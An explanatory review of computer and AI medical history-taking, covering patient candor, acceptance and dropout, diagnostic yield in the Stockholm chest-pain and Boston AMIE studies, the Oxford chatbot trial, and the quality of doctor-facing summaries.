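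Zhang and colleagues attribute both their students' openness and their shallower answers to the lack of a human listener. A human listener makes people fear judgment but also feel obliged to explain themselves. One student, who spoke English as a second language, liked that the model never seemed confused by the answers. Students disliked empty praise, and those who felt the model was listening pointed to moments when it restated their point in different words. In the earlier experiment, relevant replies of this kind made students less candid about their drinking.

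*Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education* (2026) predicts that people might give AI voice interviewers fuller answers because the conversation feels social, or more flattering ones for the same reason. None of these recent studies settles the matter, because none compared a more humanlike language model with a less humanlike one on questions whose true answers the researchers knew. The evidence shows at most that many people feel less judged by a language model than by a person. It remains unclear how much more they reveal or whether a plainer chatbot would do better.

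### When people know who will read the answers

In a clinic, somebody is supposed to read the answers. The envelope technique suggests that a later reader inhibits people less than a listener who can react at once. But a machine cannot remove people's fear of what the reader might do with the answers. The army's official form goes into a service member's health record, and reporting symptoms may affect later postings and security clearances.

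Lucas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which soldiers who answered the form anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official results showed. About half of the soldiers volunteered to answer anonymously, so they may have differed from the rest. In the team's own comparison, the same 24 guard members answered both ways and reported only two more symptoms anonymously. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a large effect.

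People may also misjudge how private a conversation is. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Some knew from the start that they could edit the transcript before the researchers received it. One group also received suggestions from an AI about which identifying details to remove. That group removed more of them but did not feel more in control of its privacy than the others. Clinics need to tell patients how their answers are stored, but patients' sense of privacy may not change to match.

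How researchers supervise a chatbot can also affect candor. A physician watched the Boston patients chat with AMIE, so they were in much the same position as the people who believed a colleague next door was watching them talk to Ellie. The supervision made the study safer, but some patients may have told AMIE less than they would have typed alone at home.

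## Which patients accept the interview and which are left out

A computer can get candid answers only from people who agree to use it and can finish the questions. Developers have reported since the 1960s that patients like the interviews, but most of these reports describe only the patients who took part. To judge how widely patients accept the interviews, a reader also needs to know how many people the researchers asked and whom they never asked.

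### How many patients took part

Slack's first patient was not typical. Slack recalls asking a tired intern to choose someone, and the intern suggested a man who was about to go home after a heart attack. The man said he would try anything once. He enjoyed himself, even though Slack had dimmed the lights because the letters on the screen were faint and a cat from a brain experiment was meowing behind the partition.

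Slack's group began studying patients' acceptance of the interview with Slack and Van Cura's *Patient reaction to computer-based medical interviewing* (1968). *A computer-based headache interview* (Bana, Leviton and colleagues, 1980) examined acceptance by both patients and physicians. In *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, Slack writes that most of his group's patients found the interviews pleasant, interesting and informative, but this describes only people who had sat down to take one.

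*Will Patients Use a Computer to Give a Medical History?* (2000) also reports how many people refused. In early 1998 the researchers approached 100 patients at the walk-in clinic of Charity Hospital in New Orleans, which treated people too poor to pay for care. To avoid picking the patients themselves, the researchers called the person whose chart was at the bottom of the pile. About a third of the patients had not finished high school, and more than half had never used a personal computer.

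Thirteen of the 100 patients refused the interview. Four could not read well enough, three felt too sick, one disliked computers and five gave no reason. The other 87 answered a short version of a commercial interview and rated it 3.27 out of 4 on average. Only four rated it below 2.5, so 83 patients took the interview and liked it. This is good evidence that poor patients without computer experience will accept a short interview when somebody helps them start.

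Fewer patients took part when the interview became a regular service. Wald, Rind and colleagues (1995), in *Patient entries in the electronic medical record*, describe an interview taken by more than 300 new patients at a primary care practice at Boston's Beth Israel Hospital. Patients accepted it well and clinicians rated it positively, but only 30 to 40 percent of the practice's new patients had used it. Wald and colleagues thought reaching the others would require better communication with patients and more convenience for everyone.

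In *Evaluation of computer-based medical histories taken by patients at home*, Slack, Kowaloff and colleagues (2012) let patients complete a medical history interview over the internet before their first visit to a new doctor. Forty began, 32 finished and rated the interview, and 23 also completed a questionnaire after the visit. Both sets of ratings were mostly positive, but the second came from little more than half of those who started. The six doctors wanted to use the family and social histories immediately for all new patients, but asked for shorter summaries of the other sections so that they could take up clinical issues in the order they preferred.

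Recent studies have reached thousands of patients. Craamer, Timmers and colleagues emailed a branching questionnaire to patients with a first appointment at one of two Dutch hospitals (*Completion Rate and Satisfaction With Online Computer-Assisted History Taking Questionnaires in Orthopedics*, 2024). Hauber, Schirm and colleagues gave patients a tablet at a cardiology practice in rural Germany (*Computer-assisted medical history taking prior to patient consultation in the outpatient care setting*, 2024).

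| Interview | People counted | Took or finished it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity Hospital, New Orleans | 100 approached | 87 | 87% |
| Boston practice, 1995 | All new patients | More than 300 | 30–40% |
| Boston, at home, 2012 | 40 who began | 32 | 80% |
| Dutch orthopedics | 5,321 invited | 4,932 | 93% |
| Dutch orthopedics | 7,065 with a first appointment | 4,932 | 70% |
| German cardiology | 2,513 approached | 2,415 | 96% |

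The two Dutch rows describe the same patients. Hospital staff invited only people who had an email address, spoke Dutch well enough and had no cognitive disorder. Some of the 1,744 patients who got no invitation may have been children, whom the study also excluded. Craamer and colleagues conclude that hospitals can now overcome the known barriers, including access, but their figures can't support this because the patients most likely to face those barriers never received the questionnaire. Smith and Grasmick (2004) enrolled 150 of 164 eligible family practice patients in *Computer interviewing in a primary care office*, and the same caution applies to their result.

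The Dutch results suggest that earlier reminders help. At the hospital that reminded patients after one and two days, 96 percent finished, compared with 89 percent at the hospital that waited five and ten days. Patients at the two hospitals may have differed in other ways, but sending reminders sooner takes almost no extra work.

### Why satisfaction scores mislead

Satisfaction scores come from an even smaller group than the patients who finish the interview. Craamer and colleagues sent 414 patients a questionnaire about the experience, and 224 replied. Those who replied gave the interview an average of 8 out of 10 for ease, but that average excludes people who had given up on it.

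Patients may also answer out of politeness. When Slack's group asked patients to compare the computer with their doctors, some said they preferred the computer and also said they preferred the doctor. Slack thought they did not want to hurt anyone's feelings.

In the German practice, patients rated the interview on the same tablet, just before seeing the doctor who had chosen it. About 90 percent called it helpful for assessing their complaints, and 95 percent expected it to benefit their treatment, which had not yet begun. Hauber and colleagues admit that the wording of their questions may have encouraged favorable answers.

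An experiment with a chatbot shows how much careless answering can affect such ratings. For *Virtual conversational agents versus online forms*, Soni, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) paid 391 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to answer the same 21 questions about their social circumstances twice, once through a chatbot called Dokbot and once through an online form, in random order. The usability questionnaire alternated praise and criticism, so a person who agreed that a tool was both easy to use and unnecessarily complex was probably not paying attention.

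Soni and colleagues removed 50 people who had agreed, or disagreed, with at least eight of the ten statements about either tool. They removed another 135 because their written comments were nonsensical, irrelevant, duplicated or copied from websites. That left 206, just over half of the original group. In a survey where every "yes" is favorable, these inattentive people would count as satisfied patients.

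Of the 206, 69.9 percent preferred the chatbot, although it took a median of 212.5 seconds, compared with 123 for the form. Before the removals, 66 percent of the full group preferred the chatbot, so the removals did not produce this preference. The chatbot scored 69.7 for usability and the form scored 67.7, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The chatbot presented one question at a time and tracked progress, while the form listed everything at once, so people may have preferred the chatbot for its layout rather than its conversation, as Soni and colleagues acknowledge. The questions were fixed, so the study offers little evidence about language models. The participants were not patients giving a history to their own doctor. More than three-quarters had a university degree, and only ten were over 60. Research staff of Doxy.me, an American company, ran the study and planned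 to develop the chatbot further.

The effect of novelty is harder to judge. Many of Soni's participants found the chatbot friendly and the form old-fashioned, and that impression may fade if people have to chat before every appointment. But at Charity Hospital, patients who had used a computer before liked the interview slightly more than those who had not. The two groups' published averages, 3.8 and 3.6, cannot both be right, because the average for all patients was 3.27.

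Patients' preferences also differ from one clinic to another. *Preserving Patient Stories*, a review of the shift to digital histories, lists a 1997 study in which 51 people at a community mental health clinic preferred the computer. In another study from the same year, 47 people with diabetes preferred a human interviewer. The difference fits the evidence on disclosure, because people with diabetes usually have less reason to fear a doctor's reaction than people describing psychiatric symptoms.

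Acceptance data for language models are still sparse and have similar weaknesses. The Boston patients who called AMIE empathetic had all agreed to join a study of it. In the telephone surveys, only people who stayed for the follow-up questions compared the AI caller with a human. To learn whether its patients will accept a chatbot, a clinic needs to count everyone it offers the chatbot to, including those who close the window after the first question.

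### Who drops out or answers badly

At Charity Hospital, patients' education had no relation to how much they liked the interview (a correlation of 0.02). Reading ability may still matter, because the four people who could not read well enough had refused the interview and so gave no rating. The researchers recorded illiteracy only when a patient mentioned it, so some of the five who refused without giving a reason may have been hiding the same difficulty.

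Some people who struggle with the questions stay and answer them anyway. Isaksen, Sandøy and colleagues (2022), in *Interviewing adolescent girls about sexual and reproductive health*, held group discussions with girls in rural Zambia who had answered questions on a tablet with headphones. One girl said she had to read, listen and press a button at the same time, so "you end up making a mistake". Others did not ask for help because they feared the research assistants would tell people that the girls couldn't use a tablet. Some assistants noticed girls rushing through in less than five minutes, about half the average time.

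Isaksen and colleagues cite a study in Zimbabwe in which adolescents admitted that they sometimes answered questions they had not understood, because they were embarrassed to ask for an explanation. The computer spared them the embarrassment of telling an interviewer about sex, but they were still embarrassed about not understanding. Such answers are worse for a doctor than refusals, because a doctor can see that a question was left blank but can't recognize a guess.

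In another Zimbabwean study, 53 percent of women with only primary schooling reported problems with an audio computer interview, compared with 10 percent of women with more education. In the Zambian trial, some girls denied a pregnancy on the tablet and then admitted it to the interviewer. Misunderstanding could explain some of these denials, but the girls said it was easier to lie in private, when the interviewer could not see that they were pregnant.

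Researchers know less about people who answer in a second language, partly because studies tend to exclude them. The home interview in Boston was open only to people whose first language was English, according to the trial registration by Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. At Charity Hospital, 99 percent of the patients spoke English as their main language.

Age seems to make only a modest difference. Older patients in New Orleans liked the interview somewhat less, but the correlation was −0.27, so age accounted for roughly 7 percent of the variation in ratings. In the German practice, 85 percent of patients aged 18 to 40 found the tablet more convenient than paper, compared with 75 percent of those over 80. Most of the other patients over 80 had no preference.

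But these were older people who were well enough to visit a clinic. Online studies are even more selective. Wilczewski, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Older adults' experience with virtual conversational agents for health data collection*, invited 334 people aged 60 and over to answer health questions from Dokbot. 277 started and 260 provided usable results. On average, they found it undemanding. They had all signed up to a website for paid online studies, nearly two-thirds had a university degree, and only five were 80 or older.

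Even in this capable group, people who had to answer 66 questions rated the chatbot's usefulness 4.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 for people who had to answer 21. A full medical history can take more than 66 questions.

Illness is a more serious obstacle than age. One of the Stuttgart patients stopped because of severe pain, and nearly a third of the 1,000 emergency patients in Stockholm did not get far enough in the interview to complete a risk score. Some patients cannot give a history to anyone. *Medical History of Elderly Patients in the Emergency Setting* reports that for 11.5 percent of patients over 75, the basic information was available only from their general practitioner. Medical students took those histories in person, so a computer interview would not have helped patients like these, who need someone to call the practice.

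### What helps, and what it costs

Recorded questions help people who cannot read, but listening takes longer than reading silently. In Zambia, the combination of text and sound confused some girls, and others had trouble with the dialect of the recordings. The team had checked its questionnaires by translating them into local languages and back again, which can reveal changes of meaning but does not ensure that the recorded speech sounds familiar. The girls and the assistants wanted more time to practice.

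Patients can use larger text without losing privacy or much time. Hauber's German team first tried its interview with older people and simplified the design. Patients could then change the text size with on-screen buttons. The team did not compare versions with and without these features, so it is unclear how much the simpler design and adjustable text contributed to the high completion rate.

A helper can solve more kinds of problems. In Stuttgart, for example, a nurse taught patients to use a mouse. According to *Will Patients Use a Computer to Give a Medical History?*, a researcher at Charity Hospital entered each patient's age and sex, then helped until the patient had chosen a main complaint. Patients had more trouble finding letters on the keyboard than understanding the program. Helping patients takes staff time, so the interview saves less time.

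It can also reduce privacy. The Zambian assistants stood a few meters in front of each girl, where they could notice that she was struggling but could not see her answers. This is a sensible compromise, but a girl who needed help still had to reveal that to the assistant. If the assistants stood closer, girls would find it easier to ask for help but harder to answer candidly.

Slack's Converse software could interview patients in English, French, Spanish or Portuguese and print the summary for the doctor in English, so the language restriction in the Boston home study looks like a design choice rather than a limit of the technology.

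Language models could make such help cheaper, since they can translate a question or explain it in simpler words. A girl who is too shy to ask an assistant what a question means might ask a chatbot. But a person who doesn't notice that they have misunderstood a question will not ask for an explanation, and nobody will have checked every translation beforehand. Typing whole sentences is harder than pressing a key for "yes", especially for people who have trouble finding letters on a keyboard. Speaking to the chatbot would avoid that, but other patients in a waiting room could hear the answers.

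## What the interview adds to diagnosis

A patient may complete the whole interview and get no better care as a result. Developers and researchers often fail to distinguish four results: the doctor has more facts, the doctor reaches the correct diagnosis, the doctor makes a better decision about tests or treatment, and the patient becomes healthier.

Collecting more facts does not guarantee a better diagnosis, better care or better health. Suppose an interview reveals that a man's chest pain comes on when he climbs stairs. If his doctor already suspects angina, the new fact does not change the suspected diagnosis. If it does point the doctor to angina, the man may get the same heart test he would have had anyway, and even the right treatment will not prevent every heart attack. Diagnostic yield is what an interview adds to reaching the correct diagnosis or ruling a disease out. For programs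 with fixed questions, researchers have measured diagnostic yield less often than the length of the history.

Most developers also want their programs to help with diagnosis. *Digital Tools Designed to Obtain the History of Present Illness From Patients* reviews 18 programs, 15 of which gave doctors a list of possible diagnoses. Five showed patients such a list or a rating of how urgent their problem was.

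### A trial that looked at doctors' decisions

The US Congress ordered an evaluation of Problem-Knowledge Couplers, a commercial program and candidate for the Defense Department's new health information network. In *A randomized outpatient trial of a decision-support information technology tool*, Apkon, Mattera, Lin and colleagues (2005) assigned 1,902 patients at military clinics in Kentucky and Florida to the program or to usual care. Before the appointment, patients in the program group had half an hour to enter their medical history with a coordinator's help. The program asked questions based on the main complaint, compared the answers with a database of medical knowledge, and suggested diagnoses and treatments. Doctors could add their own findings before reading the suggestions.

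The researchers chose 24 measures of evidence-based care, such as screening for smoking, and checked how often patients received the care they were due. Doctors provided it on 33.9 percent of 2,374 occasions in the program group and on 30.7 percent of 2,265 occasions in the usual-care group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results are consistent with anything from slightly worse care with the program to an improvement of about seven percentage points. Doctors could have done much better, because in both groups they failed to provide the care about two-thirds of the time.

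Zakim and colleagues cite this trial as finding no difference in the number of problems detected, but it measured what doctors did, not what they knew. They also rightly point out that patients got an interview at the same time as doctors got advice, so the trial cannot show what either contributed.

It also provides little evidence about diagnosis. The published percentages imply that about seven in eight of the occasions concerned screening and prevention, where the program group did slightly better (34.8 percent compared with 30.4), mainly because doctors gave more advice on diet and exercise. For acute and chronic illness, the program group did slightly worse (27.7 percent compared with 32.6), though that difference could be due to chance. Uncovering an unusual cause of high blood pressure, like the imported licorice in Smith's example, would have improved these scores little or not at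 all.

Three-quarters of the doctors agreed that the program provided high-quality information, but 70 percent disagreed that it helped them make medical decisions, and 83 percent disagreed that it took an acceptable amount of time. Patients in the program group also used more laboratory tests and medicines over the next 60 days, costing an estimated $71 more per patient. Apkon and colleagues found no strong evidence in favor of the program.

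### Ruling out a heart attack

An interview may be more useful when the doctor has one clear question to answer. About one in ten people who come to an emergency department with chest pain has acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina). Doctors have to find these patients without keeping all the others for hours of tests.

The HEAR score is a simple way to sort them. It gives up to two points each for history, electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), age and risk factors.

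| Component | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious |
| Heart tracing | Normal | Non-specific changes | Changes typical of poor blood supply |
| Age | 45 or under | 46 to 64 | 65 or over |
| Risk factors, such as diabetes | None | One or two | Three or more |

A score below 2 usually counts as very low risk. Anyone aged 65 or over already has two points, so the score can never rule out heart trouble in an older patient. For a 50-year-old with a normal tracing and no risk factors, the result depends on the history. If the patient's answers match one of the three typical features of angina, the score is 1 and the patient counts as very low risk, but a second feature raises the score to 2 and the patient needs further tests.

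Brandberg and colleagues tested whether CLEOS, the rule-based program with gated decision trees, could collect the information the score needs. Between October 2017 and May 2019, 13,044 people with chest pain came to the emergency department of Danderyd University Hospital in Stockholm. The researchers enrolled 1,000 of them when research staff were on duty. All were stable, knew enough Swedish and had a first ECG without signs of a heart attack. CLEOS supplied the history, age and risk factors, and the researchers took the ECG from the health record.

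They then looked for major adverse cardiac events within 30 days, meaning acute coronary syndrome, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, or death from heart disease. This is a proper reference standard because it doesn't depend on what a doctor wrote in the history. Of the 1,000 patients, 72 had an event. Sixty-five had acute coronary syndrome, seven had only the procedure, and nobody died of heart disease.

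The researchers could calculate the score for only 666 patients, mostly because other patients had not got far enough in the interview. The table shows what happened to these 666 patients at two cut-offs. The last row is for the HEART score, which adds a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The researchers could calculate the HEART score for 648 patients.

| Rule for low risk | Low risk, no event | Low risk, event | Higher risk, event | Higher risk, no event |
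|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAR below 2 | 189 | 2 | 47 | 428 |
| HEAR below 3 | 334 | 5 | 44 | 283 |
| HEART below 4 | 430 | 7 | 41 | 170 |

A doctor who considers sending a low-risk patient home wants to know the negative predictive value, the share of patients with a reassuring result who really are free of the disease:

negative predictive value = true negatives / (true negatives + false negatives) = 189 / (189 + 2) = 0.99

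Of the 666 patients, 617 had no event, so a doctor who told every patient they were safe, without asking anything, would have been right 93 percent of the time. The score identifies a group whose risk of an event was 1 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for all patients. That is a real gain, but it rests on only two missed events, and the confidence interval for the predictive value runs from 96 to 100 percent.

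Of the 1,000 people who started the interview, 666 had a score and 191 scored below 2. Those 191 were 29 percent of the patients with a score and 19 percent of everyone who started. Brandberg and colleagues conclude that the interview allows doctors to rule out a cardiac event safely in two-thirds of patients, but two-thirds is the share who had any score.

The published figures imply that 23 of the 334 patients without a score, or 6.9 percent, had an event, which is close to the rate among those with a score. The patients without a score were older on average, and 19 percent were born outside Europe, compared with 9 percent of those with a score. A hospital that used the interview would still have to assess everyone without a score in the usual way.

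The predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the hospital used the same score on 1,000 sicker patients, of whom 250 will have an event. At the Stockholm rates, the score would miss about 10 of the 250 and correctly reassure about 230 of the other 750. The predictive value would fall to 230 / 240, or 96 percent, even if the questions and the patients' answers were just as good as before. One in 24 reassured patients would have an event, instead of one in 96.

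Moving the cut-off from 2 to 3 would have correctly reassured another 145 patients but missed three more events. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much risk is acceptable, which cannot be determined by an interview. Adding the troponin blood test helps more. The resulting HEART score put 437 of 648 patients at low risk and missed seven events. This was a slightly higher share of missed events than with the HEAR score, but more than twice as many patients were reassured.

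Still, the answers carried diagnostic information. After the researchers adjusted for age, the tracing and risk factors, each additional point for history multiplied the odds of an event by about 2.4. Only age was a stronger predictor. Most earlier studies could show that patients told a computer more, but in this study their answers helped predict an illness that later appeared in the record.

The comparison with physicians is weaker because no doctors calculated a competing score in this study, and the researchers rely on earlier work. In one such study, the program and the physicians agreed well about risk factors such as diabetes but much less about the features of the pain, and doctors' records contained enough information for a HEART score in only a third of patients. A systematic review of 33,843 patients found that a HEAR score below 2 had a negative predictive value close to 100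 percent. Those scores did not come from computer interviews, so the Stockholm result suggests that a patient with a tablet can do about as well as the usual methods. Brandberg and colleagues note that their specificity was lower, which means that the computer's score classified fewer of the healthy patients as low risk.

The treating doctors never saw the scores, so nobody acted on them. The hospital admitted 528 of the patients to a ward or a day unit, and 292 of them went home from the day unit without an event in the following month. An early score might have spared some of these 292 the wait. But a doctor who gets a reassuring score from a tablet may order the blood test anyway, and testing this would require a study in which doctors see the scores.

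### Diagnoses from a language model

AMIE, the Google system that bases its questions on a list of gaps in the patient's story, also suggests diagnoses. In the Boston clinic study, 140 people agreed by phone to take part, 114 began a conversation and 100 finished it. Brodeur and colleagues analyzed the 98 who also kept their appointment.

The study left out many difficult cases. Clinic staff had already filtered out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people whose main complaint concerned mental health. Participants had to speak English as their primary language and have a laptop or desktop computer. More than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60, but only 39 percent of participants gave their age as 50 or over.

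Three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions chose the most reasonable final diagnosis from each patient's chart. Two of them then compared it with AMIE's ranked list, accepting both exact matches and very close ones.

| Position of the final diagnosis | Patients | Share of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| First on AMIE's list | 55 | 56% |
| Among the first three | 73 | 75% |
| Anywhere on the list (up to seven) | 88 | 90% |

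The 90 percent figure is the least informative, because a doctor who names seven possible causes of a cough will usually include the right one. The 56 percent figure means that AMIE's top diagnosis was wrong for more than four in ten patients. With so few patients, chance could move this figure by about ten points in either direction. The results also combine two models, because the team switched to a faster one midway.

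In 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. Many urgent care complaints go away by themselves, so the chart may contain only the doctor's best guess, made after reading AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher among these patients than among the 46 with a confirming test. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if some doctors had adopted AMIE's suggestions. Accuracy was still high in the tested group, so doctors adopting the suggestions cannot explain the whole result.

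The researchers also had physicians rate AMIE's list of diagnoses and the list from the doctor who saw the patient, without telling them which was which. They made the lists the same length, usually by cutting AMIE's. The ratings were similar. AMIE had only the typed conversation, whereas the doctor could examine the patient, open the health record and read AMIE's transcript. Matching the doctor with so little information is impressive, but AMIE's list may have influenced the doctor's.

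AMIE also wrote plans for tests, treatment and follow-up, which the researchers did not show to patients or doctors. The raters found these plans about as appropriate and safe as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that AMIE considered more possibilities, and therefore proposed more tests, because it had limited information.

A further analysis shows that more questions do not always lead to the right diagnosis. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which AMIE had run on in the first half of the study, to score AMIE's provisional diagnoses after every exchange. In conversations that ended with accurate diagnoses, the provisional diagnoses were already more accurate after the first exchange and improved with further questions. In the others, further questions did not help. AMIE became more confident in both groups, so a doctor could not have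 used its confidence to tell accurate diagnoses from inaccurate ones.

Every patient in the study used AMIE. With no control group, these figures cannot show how many diagnoses the doctors would have reached without it. For 44 appointments, doctors who had read the transcript or summary answered questions about it afterwards. They found it helpful for preparing in 33 cases, and in 25 they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Their answers are the study's only direct evidence about decisions, and they don't show whether the changes were improvements.

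### What zero safety stops means

A physician watched every conversation and had to stop it if the patient might harm someone, became very distressed by AMIE, risked harm from what it wrote, or asked to stop. No conversation met any of these conditions.

A hundred conversations without a stop is reassuring but does not prove that stops would be rare. If 3 percent of conversations needed one, a run of 100 without any would happen about 5 percent of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). None of the patients went on to emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE recognizes a real emergency in practice.

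Accounts differ on the number of corrections. In the preprint, the supervising physicians spoke to patients three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

Google announced the journal version on October 8, 2026, in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. News reports of that version give higher numbers than the preprint. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors made corrections or additions in up to six conversations. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one conversation with an invented statement and five with added clinical information, which would explain the total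 of six if none overlap. The journal version probably counted additions more broadly than the preprint did. Either way, supervisors made corrections or additions in only a few percent of the conversations.

The safety conditions also missed a less dramatic harm. According to Hits Radio, a doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious. Mentioning cancer may have been medically correct, but a patient who reads a list at home may worry for several days before the appointment. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but also a frightening wrong one.

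Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and one of the two physicians who scored AMIE's accuracy was a visiting researcher at Google during part of it. The researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

### Shorter consultations and healthier patients

The trial by Tao and colleagues in western China randomly assigned more than 2,000 patients, and in that respect it is the strongest of the language-model studies. Patients who first used the chatbot on their own had consultations about 29 percent shorter than those who went straight to the specialist, a difference of a little over a minute each. A specialist who sees 40 patients a day would save about 50 minutes.

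Random assignment makes it likely that the chatbot shortened the consultations, but a shorter consultation is not one of the four results. The specialist may have reached the same diagnosis sooner because the summary already contained the basic facts, or may have relied on the summary and skipped a question that would have changed the diagnosis. Consultation time alone does not show which happened. Patients also spent more time overall, because the chat took longer than the time it saved.

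Brodeur and colleagues cite research in which such interviews before a specialist visit also improved perceived care coordination. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the interviews improved diagnosis, because a doctor can feel well prepared for a visit and still make the wrong diagnosis.

Showing that computer interviews make patients healthier would take much larger trials, because serious mistakes are fairly rare. Suppose, for example, that 2 percent of the chest pain patients whom doctors send home have a cardiac event within a month, and that a computer interview would halve this rate. A trial would need about 2,300 such patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The Stockholm study enrolled 1,000 patients in all, and the Boston study analyzed 98.

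Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of General Practitioners in Britain, responded to the Boston results by calling for larger, independent studies to compare such tools with current care and measure whether patients do better. She also noted that every patient had spoken to the supervising doctor after the chat, which would not happen in ordinary use.

### When the user decides what to mention

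CLEOS and AMIE both lead the conversation. People who consult a general-purpose chatbot about a symptom usually start by typing what seems important to them, and the chatbot may answer without asking any questions.

In a randomized study in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 members of the public in the UK to identify the likely condition in medical scenarios and choose what to do next. Some used one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and others used internet searches or whatever they would usually rely on. Particle News' *Studies find AI chatbots don't improve patient decisions* gives the main figures.

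| | Relevant condition identified | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models working without users | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one. The models alone recognized the condition in almost every case, but the recognition rate was about 60 percentage points lower when a person had to describe the case and interpret the reply.

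The table also shows that a correct diagnosis does not guarantee the right next step. Even on their own, the models nearly always identified the condition but chose the right next step in little more than half of the cases. For example, a chatbot could correctly name appendicitis but still fail the patient by advising them to wait until Monday.

The loss could occur because the user leaves out a detail, the model misreads the description or answers too early, or the model names the right condition among several and the user picks another. The overall figures don't show how much each cause contributes. The 34.5 percent also shouldn't be compared directly with AMIE's 90 percent, because physicians in Boston checked whether the right diagnosis appeared on AMIE's list, whereas the Oxford figure depends on what users concluded from the conversation.

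Two users described symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in nearly the same words. The chatbot told one to rest in a dark room and urged the other to get emergency care. The model was partly at fault, since it should not give opposite advice on such similar descriptions. But the typical sign of this bleed is a severe headache that starts suddenly, and someone who types only that their head hurts badly has left out the most useful fact. A program with fixed questions can ask everyone with a bad headache how quickly it began.

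The participants did not have the symptoms themselves, so it is hard to tell whether real patients would do better or worse. Real patients might describe their own pain more carefully, and they could answer follow-up questions about details missing from the scenarios. But the participants had the relevant facts in writing, while a real patient may not know that licorice or a recent long flight matters.

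Adam Mahdi, one of the Oxford researchers, argues that developers should test how their models perform for real people. "We haven't been measuring what matters," he says in Saey's *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Examination questions give a model every fact it needs, so a high score doesn't show whether the model would have obtained those facts by asking.

The three models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. The extra knowledge may help less than expected, because the older models already identified almost every condition when given the whole case. A newer model would gain more from asking good questions before it answers.

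## Who reads the answers and acts on them

An interview can help a patient only if somebody reads the answers in time. Doctors usually see a summary, so what they learn depends on how the program writes it. Some answers, such as those about suicide, may need a response within minutes, perhaps while the clinic is closed.

### From the key press to the doctor's page

A rule-based program turns each answer into a prewritten phrase and places it under a heading in an ordinary medical note. Bachman reproduces a sample from Instant Medical History, a commercial program that by his account had more than 95 percent of the market in 2007. The patient is a 23-year-old woman with a cough. The doctor reads "Cough 7 to 10 days" under "Duration" and, under "Timing", that she coughs at night.

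The program reports only what the patient entered, but its account of her illness is awkward. It mentions her smoking three times in slightly different words. It describes the cough as continuous under one heading and paroxysmal (coming in sudden fits) under another. The sample also leaves out negative answers. Since it doesn't mention fever, a doctor cannot tell whether she denied having one or the program never asked.

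Printing every "no" would settle that, but a long list can hide the important entry, because a trivial complaint takes up as much room as a dangerous one. The doctors in the home study by Slack's group asked for shorter summaries. Physicians in *Perspectives of Family Physicians on Computer-assisted Health-risk Assessments* found a one-page summary especially useful and said it saved them time. Bachman suggests letting doctors set the amount of detail by subject, so that an ear, nose and throat specialist's patients answer many questions about ears and few about anything else. This shortens the list but gives up some of the breadth that makes computer histories more complete.

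Smith argues that doctors are good at scanning such summaries for the crucial fact, as in the case of the imported licorice. But that doctor already knew that licorice can raise blood pressure, and another might have missed it. In *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace (2013) gave 21 clinicians the hospital records of one cancer patient and a computer-written summary of another's, then asked questions about both. The summaries made a significant difference to the time clinicians needed but not to the accuracy of their answers. The summaries came from hospital data, which contain fewer minor complaints than patients' own answers do.

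Patients can also check the summary. Bachman gives them a plain-language version to read while he opens the medical one, and he and the patient often correct the history together. Smith retells a story from Allen Wenner, a South Carolina physician, about a man who scored in the range for alcoholism on a standard questionnaire. The man was furious and told his wife he would never go back. When she read his printed copy, she pointed out that he had supplied the information himself, and he eventually returned to Wenner.

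### When a language model writes the summary

A language model can read the whole conversation and combine three entries about smoking into one sentence. It can also write down something the patient never said, and readers can't tell from a fluent sentence which answer it came from. A doctor who doubts the summary has to read the transcript. Clinicians in the AMIE study by Brodeur and colleagues reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed that they had no chance to read it.

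In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University examined how a model fills gaps in a patient's history. They wrote descriptions of psychiatric patients and had a language model play them. Each simulated patient had about 200 stored memories, and the program retrieved the five that best matched each question. The patients did not volunteer thoughts of self-harm and played down drug and alcohol use when first asked.

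Six psychiatrists and psychologists each interviewed one of two simulated patients by text for about 20 minutes. GPT-4o conducted ten interviews with the same two patients, sending about as many messages as the clinicians did. The researchers then used a form to check ten facts about each patient, such as employment, family psychiatric history and cannabis use. They could mark a fact "unclear or not addressed".

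| | Clinicians (6 interviews) | GPT-4o (10 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts present in the patient that the interview brought out | 7 of 18 | 22 of 25 |
| Items left unclear or not addressed | 50% | 22% |
| Answers about topics that nobody had raised | 5 | 21 |
| Committed answers that were correct | 30 of 30 | 74 of 78 |
| Interviews that identified the safety concern | 3 of 6 | 9 of 10 |

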